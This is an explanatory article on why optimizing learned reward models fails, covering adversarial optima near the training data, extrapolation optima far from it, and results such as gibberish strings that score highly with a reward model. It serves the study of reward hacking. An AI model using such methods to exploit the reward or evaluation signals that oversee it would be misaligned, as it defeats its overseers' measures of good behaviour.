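# Where optimizing a learned reward goes wrong: near the training data or far from it

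## Learned rewards and two accounts of how they fail

A learned reward is a function, usually a neural network, that scores how good an input is. The input may be a robot's action, an image, a molecule or a piece of text. Engineers fit the function to examples or human judgments when they cannot write the scoring rule by hand. A learned reward approximates the true reward, the score the designers want. When it scores the outputs of an AI system, most often a language model, it is called a reward model.

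Developers search for inputs with a high learned reward, or train a system to produce them. This usually helps at first. But with enough searching, the highest-scoring inputs tend to be poor, and the true reward starts to fall. Optimization past that point is called overoptimization. One common explanation is that the learned reward has small local flaws close to the training examples, which a strong search will find. Another is that the trouble lies far from the examples, where the learned score keeps rising because there were no examples there to correct it. Which explanation is right affects which remedies can work, and it also matters to the dispute over whether a powerful AI system could safely maximize a learned model of human values.

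### From comparisons to a score

People find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, so language reward models usually start from pairs. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey of the method, use a question about the president of South Africa as their running example. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the annotator preferred that answer. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons, turns such choices into scores. It assumes that the chance of preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

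P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The formula turns the difference between two answers' rewards into the probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring one. Equal rewards give even odds, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Engineers typically take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and train the network to make the recorded choices as likely as possible under the formula. Adding a constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary. The network is fitted only to the answers in the dataset, so its score for any other answer depends on how it happens to generalize.

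Developers can then optimize the learned reward in several ways. Best-of-n draws n outputs from a language model and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. Reinforcement learning changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The model's distribution over answers is called its policy, and developers often add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward by an amount proportional to the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point. KL divergence measures, in nats, how much one probability distribution differs from another. For images and engineering designs, gradient ascent can adjust the input directly, in small steps toward a higher score.

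In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how optimizing a learned reward affects the true reward, using best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Because human labels are expensive, the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. When they optimized against the smaller models, the scores from those models kept rising, while the score from the large model rose and then fell.

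More comparison data increases the achievable gain in true reward, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved for a simplified setting that this gain grows roughly as the square root of the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit set by the data by only about 40%. The same law closely fitted their experiments with a 70-billion-parameter judge. However, their proof treats the true rewards of different answers as independent, so it doesn't account for trends that a network might learn from some answers and apply to others.

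### What maximization selects

The proxy error of an input is its learned reward minus its true reward. A search for inputs with high learned reward favors both high true reward and high proxy error, so the input it selects is usually somewhat overrated.

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that a decision maker who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if the errors in each estimate average out to zero. Suppose that several options are equally good and that their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors. The highest of three estimates is then too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average, and the highest of thirty by about 2.

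Selection of this kind can explain why the true reward falls short of the learned reward, but not why it declines. Gao and colleagues show that if the true reward and the error are independent and both normally distributed, the expected true reward still rises with the learned reward. With equal variances, it rises by half a point for each extra point of learned reward. In their experiments, the true reward rose and then fell, so something other than independent, normally distributed error must have caused the decline.

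One possibility is that errors are much larger for some inputs than for others. The essay *Goodhart's Curse* gives an example with ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. The highest estimate belongs to one of the −$20 actions about nine times in ten. A search over a large space likewise drifts toward whatever region has the largest upward errors.

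Ordinary test accuracy gives little warning of this, because test inputs come from the same source as the training inputs. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews a proof by Balkanski and Singer about a class of convex functions with values between 0 and 1. An algorithm can learn these functions accurately on average from samples, and can minimize them efficiently when it has full access to them. Yet no algorithm that sees only a polynomial number of samples can guarantee a result much closer than one half to the minimum. The samples determine the function's value at almost every input but not where its minimum is. The paper also shows that, for several standard algorithms, accuracy along the optimizer's own path is enough, so it matters where that path leads.

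### The adversarial account and the extrapolation account

The adversarial account starts from image classifiers, where a pixel change too small for a person to notice can flip the label. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, applied this idea to reward learning in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). It argued that all contemporary machine learning systems that solve non-trivial tasks probably have exploitable weaknesses. A system trained against a learned reward model gets more reward by exploiting weaknesses in that model, so exploitation is part of its training objective. Exploitation requires no malice or insight, since the "adversary" may just be gradient descent. In its simplest form, the account predicts an adversarial optimum, which is a high-scoring input close to real data, reached by a small change that exploits a local flaw.

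FAR.AI's evidence includes an attack on KataGo, a superhuman program for the board game Go. Its researchers trained an attacker with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and the attacker won 97% of its games against KataGo. This is good evidence that high ability does not remove exploitable weaknesses, but much weaker evidence that those weaknesses lie near the training data.

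In the extrapolation account, the learned reward fails in regions the training data doesn't cover. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. Suppose that longer answers were better throughout the training comparisons, and the reward model learned to score length as good without limit. Optimization would then produce longer and longer answers, and the score would keep rising after the extra length had stopped helping. Such an answer is an extrapolation optimum, an input far from all the data that scores highly because the learned reward continues a trend beyond the examples. How far a network continues a trend depends on its architecture. The researchers had seen optimized policies write very long answers where a short one would have been preferable. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in designing new objects from a fixed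 dataset, where optimizers exploit a model's inaccuracies in unseen regions.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, looked for this during reinforcement learning. They called an answer unsupported if it contained a token (a word or piece of a word) with zero probability under a model of the reward training data. The reward model agreed with a stronger judge on 75.91% of comparisons with supported answers, but on only 58.10% of those with unsupported ones. Unsupported answers also became more common as training went on. The reward model therefore did worse on out-of-distribution answers, meaning answers unlike those in its training data. The lower accuracy doesn't show that a continued trend was the cause, because scattered mistakes in both directions would also lower it.

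### Distance and cause

Each account combines a claim about how far the optimum lies from the data with a claim about what causes its high score. In the adversarial account, the optimum is near the data and a local flaw in the learned reward causes the high score, while in the extrapolation account, the optimum is far from the data and the high score comes from a trend that the learned reward continues. Other combinations of distance and cause are possible.

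In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to find meaningless strings that a leading reward model would score highly. Their most successful attack averaged +43.78, compared with +17.48 for reference answers from GPT-5. Strings of random tokens, which are also nothing like ordinary text, averaged −3.42, so distance from the data cannot explain the high scores by itself. The high-scoring strings are distant adversarial optima, which are inputs far from all data that score highly because of a specific pattern found by search, while most inputs equally far away score low.

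| Distance from the data | Cause of the high score | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | Local flaw | Adversarial optimum | A photograph with slightly altered pixels and a much higher score |
| Near | Continued trend | No special name; the error is usually small | An answer slightly longer than any in the dataset |
| Far | Specific pattern | Distant adversarial optimum | The gibberish of Zhang and colleagues |
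| Far | Continued trend | Extrapolation optimum | An answer many times longer than any in the dataset |

Published work often doesn't clearly distinguish these cases. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin et al., 2025) uses the term "adversarial examples" for low-quality responses that are out-of-distribution and still receive high rewards. This definition doesn't require a response to be near the training data, and it doesn't explain why the response scores well.

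Establishing why an optimum scores well is harder than measuring how far it lies from the training data. Low scores for random inputs show that not everything far away scores well, but the score may still rise along one direction among thousands, and random inputs will seldom lie on it. Changing the optimum slightly and tracking the score along the path from the data are more informative tests. If a broad trend is responsible, the score should climb fairly steadily along the path and stay high after small changes, whereas a specific pattern may stop working when a few of its parts change. Both can contribute, since a search may follow a trend for some distance and pick up specific patterns on the way.

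### What counts as near

"Near" has meaning only relative to a measure of distance. For images, the usual measure is some total of the differences between corresponding pixels. If a picture of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, shifts sideways by one pixel, every black pixel turns white and every white pixel turns black. The pixel distance is then as large as it can be, yet a person sees the same stripes. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, makes the same point about slight shifts and rotations of ordinary images. He adds that removing a few important edges can change what a person sees while barely changing the pixel distance. A behavioral study, *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), found that neither pixel distances nor several alternatives, including one based on a neural network's internal representation,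 matched human perception.

A text's distance from the training data could be measured in at least three ways: by the number of edited words, the change in meaning, or the probability of the text under the training data. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025), which tests reward models on reworded inputs, turns "Name two animal species that live in the ocean" into "Identify two species of animals that inhabit the sea," which changes most of the words but keeps the meaning.

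Probability can give a different result from both. Under Dai and colleagues' definition, a single zero-probability token makes a whole answer unsupported, so an answer could differ from a training example by one word and still count as out-of-distribution. Some of the errors behind their 58.10% figure may therefore be only a few edits away from the training data, which makes the figure less useful for deciding between the two accounts.

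KL divergence compares whole policies, usually measuring change from the initial policy, which need not match the data used to train the reward model. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produced a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimization, and they advise against using KL to compare the two methods. Even choosing the best of 60,000 answers gives a KL divergence of only about 10 nats. They also point out that a very small, targeted change to a policy could alter its behavior substantially while increasing KL only slightly.

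### "Extremal" and "adversarial" in Goodhart's law

A different vocabulary comes from work on Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimizing a proxy can break its relation to the goal:

- Regressional: selecting for the proxy also selects for noise, as in the optimizer's curse.
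- Extremal: selection leads into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds.
- Causal: an intervention changes the relation between proxy and goal.
- Adversarial: another agent, with different goals, causes the breakdown.

Extremal failures come in two forms. In "model insufficiency", the learned relation was only approximately right, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. In a "change in regime", the relation itself differs in the new region, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds faster than it was built for.

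An extrapolation optimum is extremal in this sense. A distant adversarial optimum is too, if the search has no goals of its own. An adversarial optimum near the data is harder to classify, because whether it lies outside the familiar region depends on how distance is measured. "Adversarial" is used here as it is for image classifiers, where it describes an input and does not require a second agent.

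The difference affects how to read Gao and colleagues, who use the Goodhart terms. They expected extremal effects to cause most of the fall in true reward. They expected no adversarial effects because their models were too weak to actively manipulate the reward model. This leaves open whether the optimized answers exploited small local flaws in the reward model.

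## Small changes near the data that raise a learned score

Even a learned reward that is a plain weighted sum can have an adversarial optimum, which is a high-scoring input close to real data, because thousands of tiny changes to an input can each raise the score slightly and together raise it a lot. Most research on this effect is on image classifiers, which compute a score for each possible label. Raising the score of a wrong label is the same mathematical problem as raising a learned reward, except that an attack on a classifier can stop once the label changes.

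### How small changes add up

Suppose that an input x has n coordinates, such as the brightness values of an image, and that its score is w·x: each coordinate multiplied by its weight, then summed. Now raise every coordinate that has a positive weight by ε, and lower every coordinate that has a negative weight by ε. Each term in the sum grows by ε times the size of its weight, so the score rises by

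ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows that even simple linear models are vulnerable to small changes in their input. If each coordinate moves by at most ε in the direction that raises the model's score, the small increases add up, and the total keeps growing as coordinates are added.

With 10,000 coordinates, weights that are all 0.01 in size, and an ε of 0.05, the aligned change adds 0.05 × 10,000 × 0.01 = 5 to the score. If the signs of the changes are random instead, most of the contributions cancel, and the total has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of ε√(w₁² + … + wₙ²) = 0.05. If the coordinates of ordinary inputs vary independently with a variance of 1, the scores of those inputs have a standard deviation of 1, so the aligned change moves the score by five standard deviations but each coordinate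 by only 0.05 standard deviations. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a lead of 5 corresponds to a predicted probability of 99.3% that a person prefers the altered input.

When all the weights have the same size m, the aligned change adds εmn to the score and a random one typically adds εm√n, so the aligned change adds √n times as much. In the table, ε stays at 0.05 and the weights shrink as n grows, so that ordinary scores always have a standard deviation of 1.

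| Coordinates | Aligned change adds | Random change typically adds | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 times |
| 3,072 (a 32 × 32 color image) | 2.8 | 0.05 | 55 times |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.05 | 100 times |
| 150,528 (a 224 × 224 color image) | 19.4 | 0.05 | 388 times |

A chosen change has less advantage over random noise when the weights are unequal, and almost none when one weight dominates. Real coordinates are also not independent, since neighboring pixels tend to brighten and darken together, so the comparison with ordinary variation is only a guide. Still, a chosen change can shift a learned reward a lot even when random noise of the same size barely affects it.

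Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. An aligned change with an ε of 0.25, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, raised the error rate to 99%. The change is visible, but people can still read the digits.

### Neural networks and text

Each unit in a ReLU network outputs max(0, input), so it is either off or passes its input on unchanged. As long as no unit switches on or off, the network is a linear function of its input. The input space therefore divides into regions, each with its own gradient, which takes the place of w in the calculation above. That calculation is exact only until the change crosses into another region. A search then has to recompute the gradient, which is why stronger attacks take many small steps.

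In practice, a single step often has a large effect. Goodfellow and colleagues computed the gradient once, moved every pixel by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, and made a neural network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits with an average confidence of 97.6%. On large photographs, shifting each pixel value by 0.007 was enough to change one network's answer.

The smallest edit to a text replaces, adds or deletes one token, so text has no equivalent of a tiny ε. Even a single token, such as "not", can reverse the meaning of an answer. A search can use the gradient to guess which replacement will raise the score, but the replacement is a jump that may cross many regions, so the search has to check its guess by scoring the new text.

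Text instead offers a large number of alternatives. An answer of 100 tokens, with a vocabulary of 50,000, allows about 5 million single-token replacements. As a rough illustration, suppose their effects on the score are independent, follow the same normal distribution and add up. The five best replacements would then raise the score by about 25 standard deviations of a single edit's effect, while five random ones would typically move it by about 2. Real edits are far from independent, so this overstates the gain. Many of the best edits would also damage the answer, and an optimizer can exploit a flaw in the reward model only if the score rises despite the damage.

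### Excess linearity

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that trained networks have this weakness because they are too linear. Engineers choose units such as ReLUs because nearly linear networks are easy to train, but near-linearity also lets small changes to the input add up. The researchers also used linearity to explain why an image that fools one network often fools another. They argued that networks trained on the same task learn similar weights, so they are vulnerable to similar changes. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an altered digit, they gave it the same wrong label 84.6% of the time.

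In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested the linearity assumption directly by developing a method that finds every point where a ReLU network's gradient changes along a line between two inputs. Steps in the adversarial direction crossed more linear regions than random steps did, the opposite of what the simplest version of the explanation implies. This shows that networks are not unusually linear in the directions where they fail, although the slope may still be approximately constant if the gradient changes only slightly at each boundary.

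Linearity also does not explain why the weights point in directions that people consider irrelevant. A linear function that depended only on features people care about would respond strongly to small changes in those features and not at all to changes in anything else.

### Predictive features that people do not use

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that the directions are often relevant after all. It calls a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it stays useful after an adversary makes small changes to the input. Some features are useful but not robust. For example, a faint texture might be common in pictures of cats, and training only for accuracy does not penalize a classifier for using it.

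To test this, the researchers slightly altered an image of a dog, for example, so that a classifier labeled it a cat, and put it in a new training set with the label "cat". They did this for a whole dataset, so nearly every label looked wrong to a person. A new network trained on these images classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, where guessing would get 10%. If the alterations were meaningless noise, the network should have learned nothing about the real classes. When the researchers used the same wrong label for every image of a given class, so that the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer, accuracy was still 43.7%.

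This is strong evidence that small changes can carry real information about labels. It doesn't show that all of them do, and Ilyas and colleagues noted that adversarial examples could have other causes too. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the features are outside this setting. It argues that a network can't learn good general representations from them alone, as it should be able to if they were as useful as ordinary image features.

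Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) later found two kinds of flaw. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, they repeated the relabeling experiment and got similar results, with 62.0% and 33.4% accuracy. They then trained four more copies of the attacked classifier from different random starting weights. An altered image that relies on a predictive feature should affect the copies too, while one that relies on a quirk of a single network should hardly affect them. When the changes were at most one brightness level out of 255, 64% of the successful attacks barely affected the copies. When the changes were up to eight levels, only 0.2% did. The smallest changes therefore mostly exploited quirks, and somewhat larger ones exploited features that all the copies had learned.

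The quirks were also fragile. The researchers made a set of altered images to fool one network but not its copies. After random flips, crops, small rotations and color changes, the network labeled about 86% of these images correctly, but it still mislabeled about 95% of ordinary adversarial images. Networks trained on the quirk-based images did no better than guessing.

The distinction matters for learned rewards because a second reward model, trained on the same comparisons from a different random start, should expose many of the first one's quirks but would probably share its predictive features. Formatting is a plausible feature of this kind in text, though people can see it, unlike a faint texture. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, note that reward models favor certain formatting and surface patterns that don't necessarily accompany correct reasoning. On school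 mathematics problems, their best-of-n accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 answers. They attribute the fall to unusual answers that score well because of such patterns, although the accuracy figures don't show which patterns were responsible.

### Directions in which the data never varies

A third explanation is that training leaves some weights at their random initial values. If a corner pixel is black, with a value of zero, in every training image, the first-layer weights on that pixel never change, because gradient descent changes each of these weights in proportion to its input. Brightening the pixel then affects the network's output according to those random weights.

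Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, extended this from single pixels to any direction in which the training inputs have no component. Suppose that the inputs have d dimensions, and that ℓ of these are perpendicular to all the data. The network has m units, of which k are active for a given input. With high probability, the slope of the score in the perpendicular directions is at least

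√(kℓ / 2md)

If half the units are active and nine-tenths of the dimensions are empty, the slope is about 0.47. An input with 10,000 coordinates of typical size 1 has a length of 100. If the slope stayed the same, moving the input about 10.5, roughly a tenth of its length, would change the score by 5. A large slope doesn't guarantee a successful attack, so Melamed and colleagues also proved that a successful attack exists when there are enough empty dimensions relative to the number of units. The same direction works for every input on the data subspace, though the distance needed varies.

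They also tested the proposed cause by reducing the first layer's starting weights in a three-layer network trained on handwritten digits compressed to 32 dimensions. Attacks perpendicular to the data then required larger changes, but attacks within the data subspace became hardly any more difficult. Untrained weights therefore explain the perpendicular attacks well, but the attacks within the subspace must have another cause.

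The theorems cover two-layer networks in which only the first layer is trained, and data that lies exactly in a flat subspace. Real images lie only approximately in such a subspace. In CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 directions contain 95% of the variance. The data still varies somewhat in the other directions, so training does affect the weights there, but based on much less information.

### One cause for near and far errors

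Untrained weights can also cause errors far from the data. In a direction in which the training examples don't vary, training doesn't correct the score's slope, however far the input moves. A search restricted to small changes would find an adversarial optimum. Without the restriction, it could continue in the same direction to an input unlike any in the dataset. In a ReLU network, the score eventually becomes linear along any such path and may rise. This slope comes from the random starting weights, while a preference for long answers is learned from the examples, but neither has examples further out to correct it. A single flaw can therefore fit both the adversarial account and the extrapolation account.

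Excess linearity can also produce high scores far from the data. In the example with 10,000 coordinates, an ε of 0.05 adds 5 to the score and an ε of 5 adds 500, but at 5 the input looks nothing like the data. Goodfellow and colleagues increased ε for one image of a digit and found that the network's predictions became more extreme as the image became unrecognizable. They also gave a network images of random noise, and it assigned more than 50% probability to some digit for 98.35% of them. A different type of network, whose confidence falls with distance from learned examples, made no such errors on the noise.

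In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) adjusted random noise until a classifier assigned it a chosen label with at least 90% confidence. For a standard CIFAR-10 classifier, they estimated that the resulting images spread across about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class by the same measure. A region with that many dimensions passes close to almost every point, whether photograph or noise. Across 18 networks, those that better resisted small adversarial changes had confident regions with fewer dimensions, and these regions were further from random noise.

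The dimension and distance figures are not fully independent. If a noise image needs only a slight adjustment, the adjusted images will be spread out almost as widely as the noise was. The high dimension may therefore partly result from confident errors lying close to every starting point. That closeness is the important finding here, and the researchers report that distance from noise is a good proxy for distance from natural images.

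Salvatore and colleagues found the same with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption, which is closer to a learned reward than a classifier is. Real photographs score about 0.3 against a simple caption, and white noise scores about 0.25. Gradient ascent from noise produced images that still looked like noise but scored at least 0.6. Salvatore and colleagues think language models probably have a similar problem, where a vast number of meaningless token sequences make any given next word likely, but they didn't measure this.

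### Errors on the data distribution itself

Highly accurate networks can also fail on inputs that belong to the data distribution, so empty directions cannot explain every error. *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) showed this with artificial data whose distribution was known exactly. Each input was a point in 500 dimensions on one of two spheres with the same center, one with radius 1 and the other with radius 1.3. The task was to identify which sphere the point was on.

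The researchers trained a ReLU network on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then used gradients to search for errors while keeping each point exactly on its sphere, so every point was a legitimate input with a known label. They found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The flaw also extended off the data. In one direction, the network confidently assigned points more than 2 units from the center to the inner sphere.

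A simpler network shows how this can happen. In effect, it squares each of 500 (rotated) coordinates, multiplies each square by a coefficient, and checks whether the sum exceeds 1. This rule is perfect only if every coefficient lies between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, the network made no errors on 20 million test points, yet more than 300 of its coefficients were outside that range. On a typical point, the coordinates are all of similar size, so coefficients that are too high cancel out those that are too low. An error requires a point that lies mostly along the badly fitted axes, which random sampling almost never produces but following a gradient readily finds.

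With more data (50 million points), this network learned a perfect rule. But when the researchers started from a perfect rule and kept training, errors reappeared within 1,000 steps. Training reduced the average loss, but the worst-case loss rose.

Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to any classifier of these spheres. Most of the surface of a sphere in n dimensions lies within about 1/√n of any given equator, so even a small patch of errors is near most points. In 500 dimensions, if a classifier gets 1% of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance to the nearest error can be at most about 0.10. Doubling that distance would require an error rate below about 1 in 600,000. The trained networks came close to the limit, which means that their errors were arranged about as favorably as possible but were too numerous.

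The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* contrasts this result with that of Ilyas and colleagues. In their feature experiments, training succeeded too well, finding real patterns that people ignore. On the spheres, it missed the rule that every point has length exactly 1 or 1.3, which a person might guess from far fewer examples. The essay applies this to AI systems that judge whether an action is good, whose judgments may be right on virtually all natural inputs and still be unsafe as the target of an enormous search.

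It is less certain how closely the spheres resemble real data. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the data but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from it. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3, so errors on real images are closer than geometry requires. Even on the spheres, how hard it is to avoid errors depends on the method. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a classifier that compares the distances between points, which are reliably shorter on the inner sphere. With a modest amount of data, it makes almost no errors on ordinary or adversarial points.

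## Growth far from the data and when it levels off

Far from its training data, a ReLU network's score changes at a constant rate along any straight path. If the score rises along one of these paths, the learned reward has no maximum, because going further always increases it. Many current networks, including most language reward models, contain normalization steps that cap the score, but the cap can be far above the scores of ordinary inputs.

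### Why the score ends in a straight line

Start at any input x and keep moving in a direction v. The points x + tv, for every t from zero upward, form a ray. The score along the ray eventually becomes linear, for the following reasons:

1. A ReLU network has finitely many linear regions, because each one corresponds to a pattern of units switched on or off, and N units allow at most 2^N patterns.
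2. Each region is convex, which means that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Units in the first layer switch on or off at flat boundaries. For a given first-layer pattern, the second layer receives a linear function of x, so its units also switch at flat boundaries, and the same holds for every later layer. A region with flat boundaries on all sides, each of which keeps everything on one side of it, is always convex.
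3. The ray can't leave a region and come back. If it did, the points in between would lie on a straight line between two points of the region, so they would belong to the region too.
4. The ray visits each region at most once, and there are finitely many regions, so it must reach a last one and stay there. From then on, the score is a + st, where s is the final slope.

The score has a maximum if and only if its final slope is zero or negative along every ray. For example, a network with two units can compute −|x|, which peaks at zero and falls in both directions. But an image or a molecule can vary in thousands of dimensions, and ordinary training does nothing to make the score level off or fall in all of them.

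### Confidence far from the data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved the result for rays from the origin and applied it to classifiers. A classifier turns its label scores into probabilities with softmax, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula to more than two options. In the last region a ray enters, each label's score changes linearly with distance, at its own slope. The label with the largest slope eventually leads by a margin that grows with distance, so its probability approaches 100%. This happens in almost every direction, as long as no region gives two labels exactly the same weights, and such a match would be very unlikely in a normally trained network.

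The theorem implies less about a learned reward, because one of a classifier's labels must score highest, whereas a learned reward has a single score, which may fall along the ray. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the predicted probability that a person prefers the distant input to a fixed reference approaches 100% if the final slope is positive and zero if it is negative. The prediction is extremely confident either way, but an optimizer will search for rays along which the score rises.

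To test the theorem, Hein and colleagues took 10,000 images of random noise and multiplied each image's pixel values by a growing factor until a classifier was 99.9% confident, which happened for every image. The median factor was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits, and between 8 and 28 for three classifiers of color images. Most of the scaled images were invalid because their pixel values exceeded the maximum brightness, and the theorem assumes that inputs can grow without limit. But when the researchers moved the values back into the valid range, the classifiers were still more than 95% confident about at least 98.7% of the images, so limiting the range of inputs doesn't necessarily prevent confident errors.

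Within the valid range, searching affected the digit classifier's confidence more than distance from the data did. The classifier was 46% confident, on average, about blurred noise images. After a search that changed each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, its average confidence was 100%, though the images still looked nothing like digits. These are distant adversarial optima, because most noise images just as far from the data received much lower confidence.

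Hein and colleagues also trained classifiers to be unsure about noise, including the image near each random one that a search found to get the highest confidence. For digits, the median scaling factor needed for 99.9% confidence rose from 1.5 to about 3 × 10^15. For CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, it stayed at 9.9. The theorem applies to the retrained networks too, so training can move confident errors further from the data but can't remove them. The researchers concluded that only a different architecture could. One candidate is the radial basis function network, whose confidence falls with distance from learned examples. Hein and colleagues proved that, far enough from the data, such a network assigns almost equal probability to every label.

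### How soon the line begins

The ray argument doesn't say where the last region starts, so it could be too far away for any realistic search to reach. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved a stronger result for a two-layer ReLU network. They assumed the network is infinitely wide, starts from suitably scaled random weights, and learns by gradient descent with infinitely small steps on the squared error. Under these conditions, known as the neural tangent kernel regime, theorists can calculate what a network will learn.

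Xu and colleagues proved that as an input moves away from the origin in a fixed direction, the slope of the score approaches a constant at a rate of O(1/t), where t is the input's distance from the origin. At ten times the distance, the upper bound on the gap between the slope and the constant is therefore a tenth as large. The constant depends on the training data and the direction.

Ordinary networks became almost linear right at the edge of the training data, even sooner than one might expect from this rate. The researchers trained networks of different depths and widths, then fitted straight lines to their predictions outside the training range. The lines always explained more than 99% of the variation in the predictions.

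Continuing in a straight line can be correct when the true function is linear. Xu and colleagues proved that, in the same setting, a network learns a linear function correctly everywhere if it has enough training examples and they cover every direction around the origin. In their experiments, networks also extrapolated linear functions well, but failed on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. Errors on linear functions were much larger when one coordinate had the same value in every training example, or when some coordinates were always negative. The constant coordinate is a simple case of the empty directions that Melamed and colleagues studied.

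Xu and colleagues connect missing directions with misleading correlations. If every camel in an image collection stands in a desert, no example separates the two features. Similarly, if the long answers in a set of comparisons are always careful, a reward model may reward length, care or both. It can predict all the recorded preferences correctly and still extrapolate the wrong trend.

### A spike near the data and a slope beyond it

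An example with a single number as input shows how a local flaw and a continued trend compete. Suppose that the true reward is x − x²/10, which rises to 2.5 at x = 5 and then falls. The training data covers only 0 to 4, where the true reward is still rising, and a ReLU network fits it closely. At x = 4, the true reward is 2.4 and its slope is 0.2. The network continues at that slope, so for x above 4 the learned reward is

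2.4 + 0.2 × (x − 4)

At x = 20, the network predicts 5.6, but the true reward is −20.

Suppose the learned reward also has a narrow spike of height 3 at x = 3. The true reward there is 2.1, so the learned reward is 5.1. The line beyond the data reaches 5.1 only at x = 17.5. The spike therefore has the highest score unless the search can go past x = 17.5, in which case the furthest input it can reach scores highest.

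| Range of the search | Highest-scoring input | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 3 | 5.1 | 2.1 |
| 0 to 20 | 20 | 5.6 | −20 |
| 0 to 40 | 40 | 9.6 | −120 |
| 0 to 100 | 100 | 21.6 | −900 |

The size of the search space therefore determines whether the best-scoring input is an adversarial optimum or an extrapolation optimum. The line overtakes the spike at a distance beyond the data equal to the spike's lead divided by the slope, here 2.7 / 0.2 = 13.5. With a taller spike or a gentler slope, the optimum would stay near the data in larger search spaces.

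The spike also does much less harm than the slope. Choosing the spike gives a true reward of 2.1, only 0.4 below the best possible value. Just beyond x = 17.5, the learned reward is almost the same as at the spike, but the true reward is about −13. The spike does little harm partly because it sits on a fairly good input. A spike on a bad input near the data would do more harm, but no more than the worst input there, while the true reward along the slope falls without limit.

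Slightly more data would remove the extrapolation optimum but not the spike. If the examples covered 0 to 6, they would include the peak, and the network would continue downward at a slope of −0.2. It would predict −0.4 at x = 20, which is still wrong by almost 20 points, but a search for high scores would not go there.

*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for correct extrapolation: the network must be able to represent the true function exactly, and the data must determine which of the functions it can represent is the right one. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but it won't produce the other 47 after training on three. In the example with data from 0 to 4, the true reward meets neither condition, because a ReLU network can't represent a curve exactly and the data ends before the peak. Extending the data to 6 reveals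 the downturn, which is enough to stop a search from moving right indefinitely, even though the network still can't represent the curve exactly.

### Activation functions other than ReLU

Language models often use smoother units such as GELU, which multiplies its input by the probability that a standard normal variable is smaller than that input. The result is close to max(0, input) for large positive or negative inputs, but it curves near zero instead of having a corner. The ray argument doesn't apply directly because a network of these units isn't piecewise linear.

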